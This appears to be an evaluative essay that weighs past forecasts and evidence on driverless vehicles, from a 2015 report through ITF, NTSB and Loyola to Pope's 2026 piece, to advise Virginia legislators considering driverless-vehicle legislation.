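The 2015 report had almost no evidence from driverless services because hardly any existed. It described most of the core technology as available and much of it as mature, and noted that many companies had announced highly automated vehicles from 2017. It envisaged the first automated taxis travelling at up to 40 km/h with dedicated infrastructure, but Waymo opened a driverless service on ordinary streets in 2020. The report said there was no realistic date for taxis that could go anywhere.

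Later forecasts also needed correcting. The International Transport Forum's *Preparing Infrastructure for Automated Vehicles* (2023) acknowledged slower progress than the forum had expected, as TransportXtra's *ITF report looks at preparing Infrastructure for Automated Vehicles* (2023) notes. The forum's report drew on a working group and interviews with policymakers and developers. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, described the UN rules as arriving a decade after early predictions had failed. Private driverless cars haven't appeared in the large numbers that were feared, since driverless taxis came first.

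Loyola had much more real experience to draw on in 2025, but some of his argument rests on weak evidence. He attributes 94% of crashes to human error. That figure comes from a NHTSA survey that looked for the last failure before each crash, and NHTSA warned against treating that failure as the cause. Even if the figure were right, removing the driver would not prevent all of those crashes, because software also makes mistakes. He also states that all Level 4 vehicles run under limited federal exemptions, but Waymo's cars don't need one. This error matters because he presents larger exemptions as perhaps the simplest way to expand the industry.

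He also repeats a plan for up to 10,000 automated shuttles in Hamburg by 2030. Moia's 2026 trial there was due to use at most ten vans.

The NTSB's recommendations have the firmest evidence behind them, since its investigators examined actual failures in detail. But a few crashes can't show how often a system fails or whether it is safer than a human driver. Insurance claims and mileage data are better for that, but less useful for explaining why a particular car didn't stop. Buckley and colleagues drew on interviews with cities and operators, but they completed most of their work before Waymo's largest expansion and its school-bus recall.

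Virginia's legislators will have better evidence than any of these authors had. Pope (2026), in *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*, expected them to consider legislation in 2027. They can study the record of several thousand driverless taxis in other states, including recalls, and ask which problems a permit would have prevented. They should be more cautious about using Waymo's record to judge other companies, because the proposed pilot would also cover heavy lorries and buses with different software.
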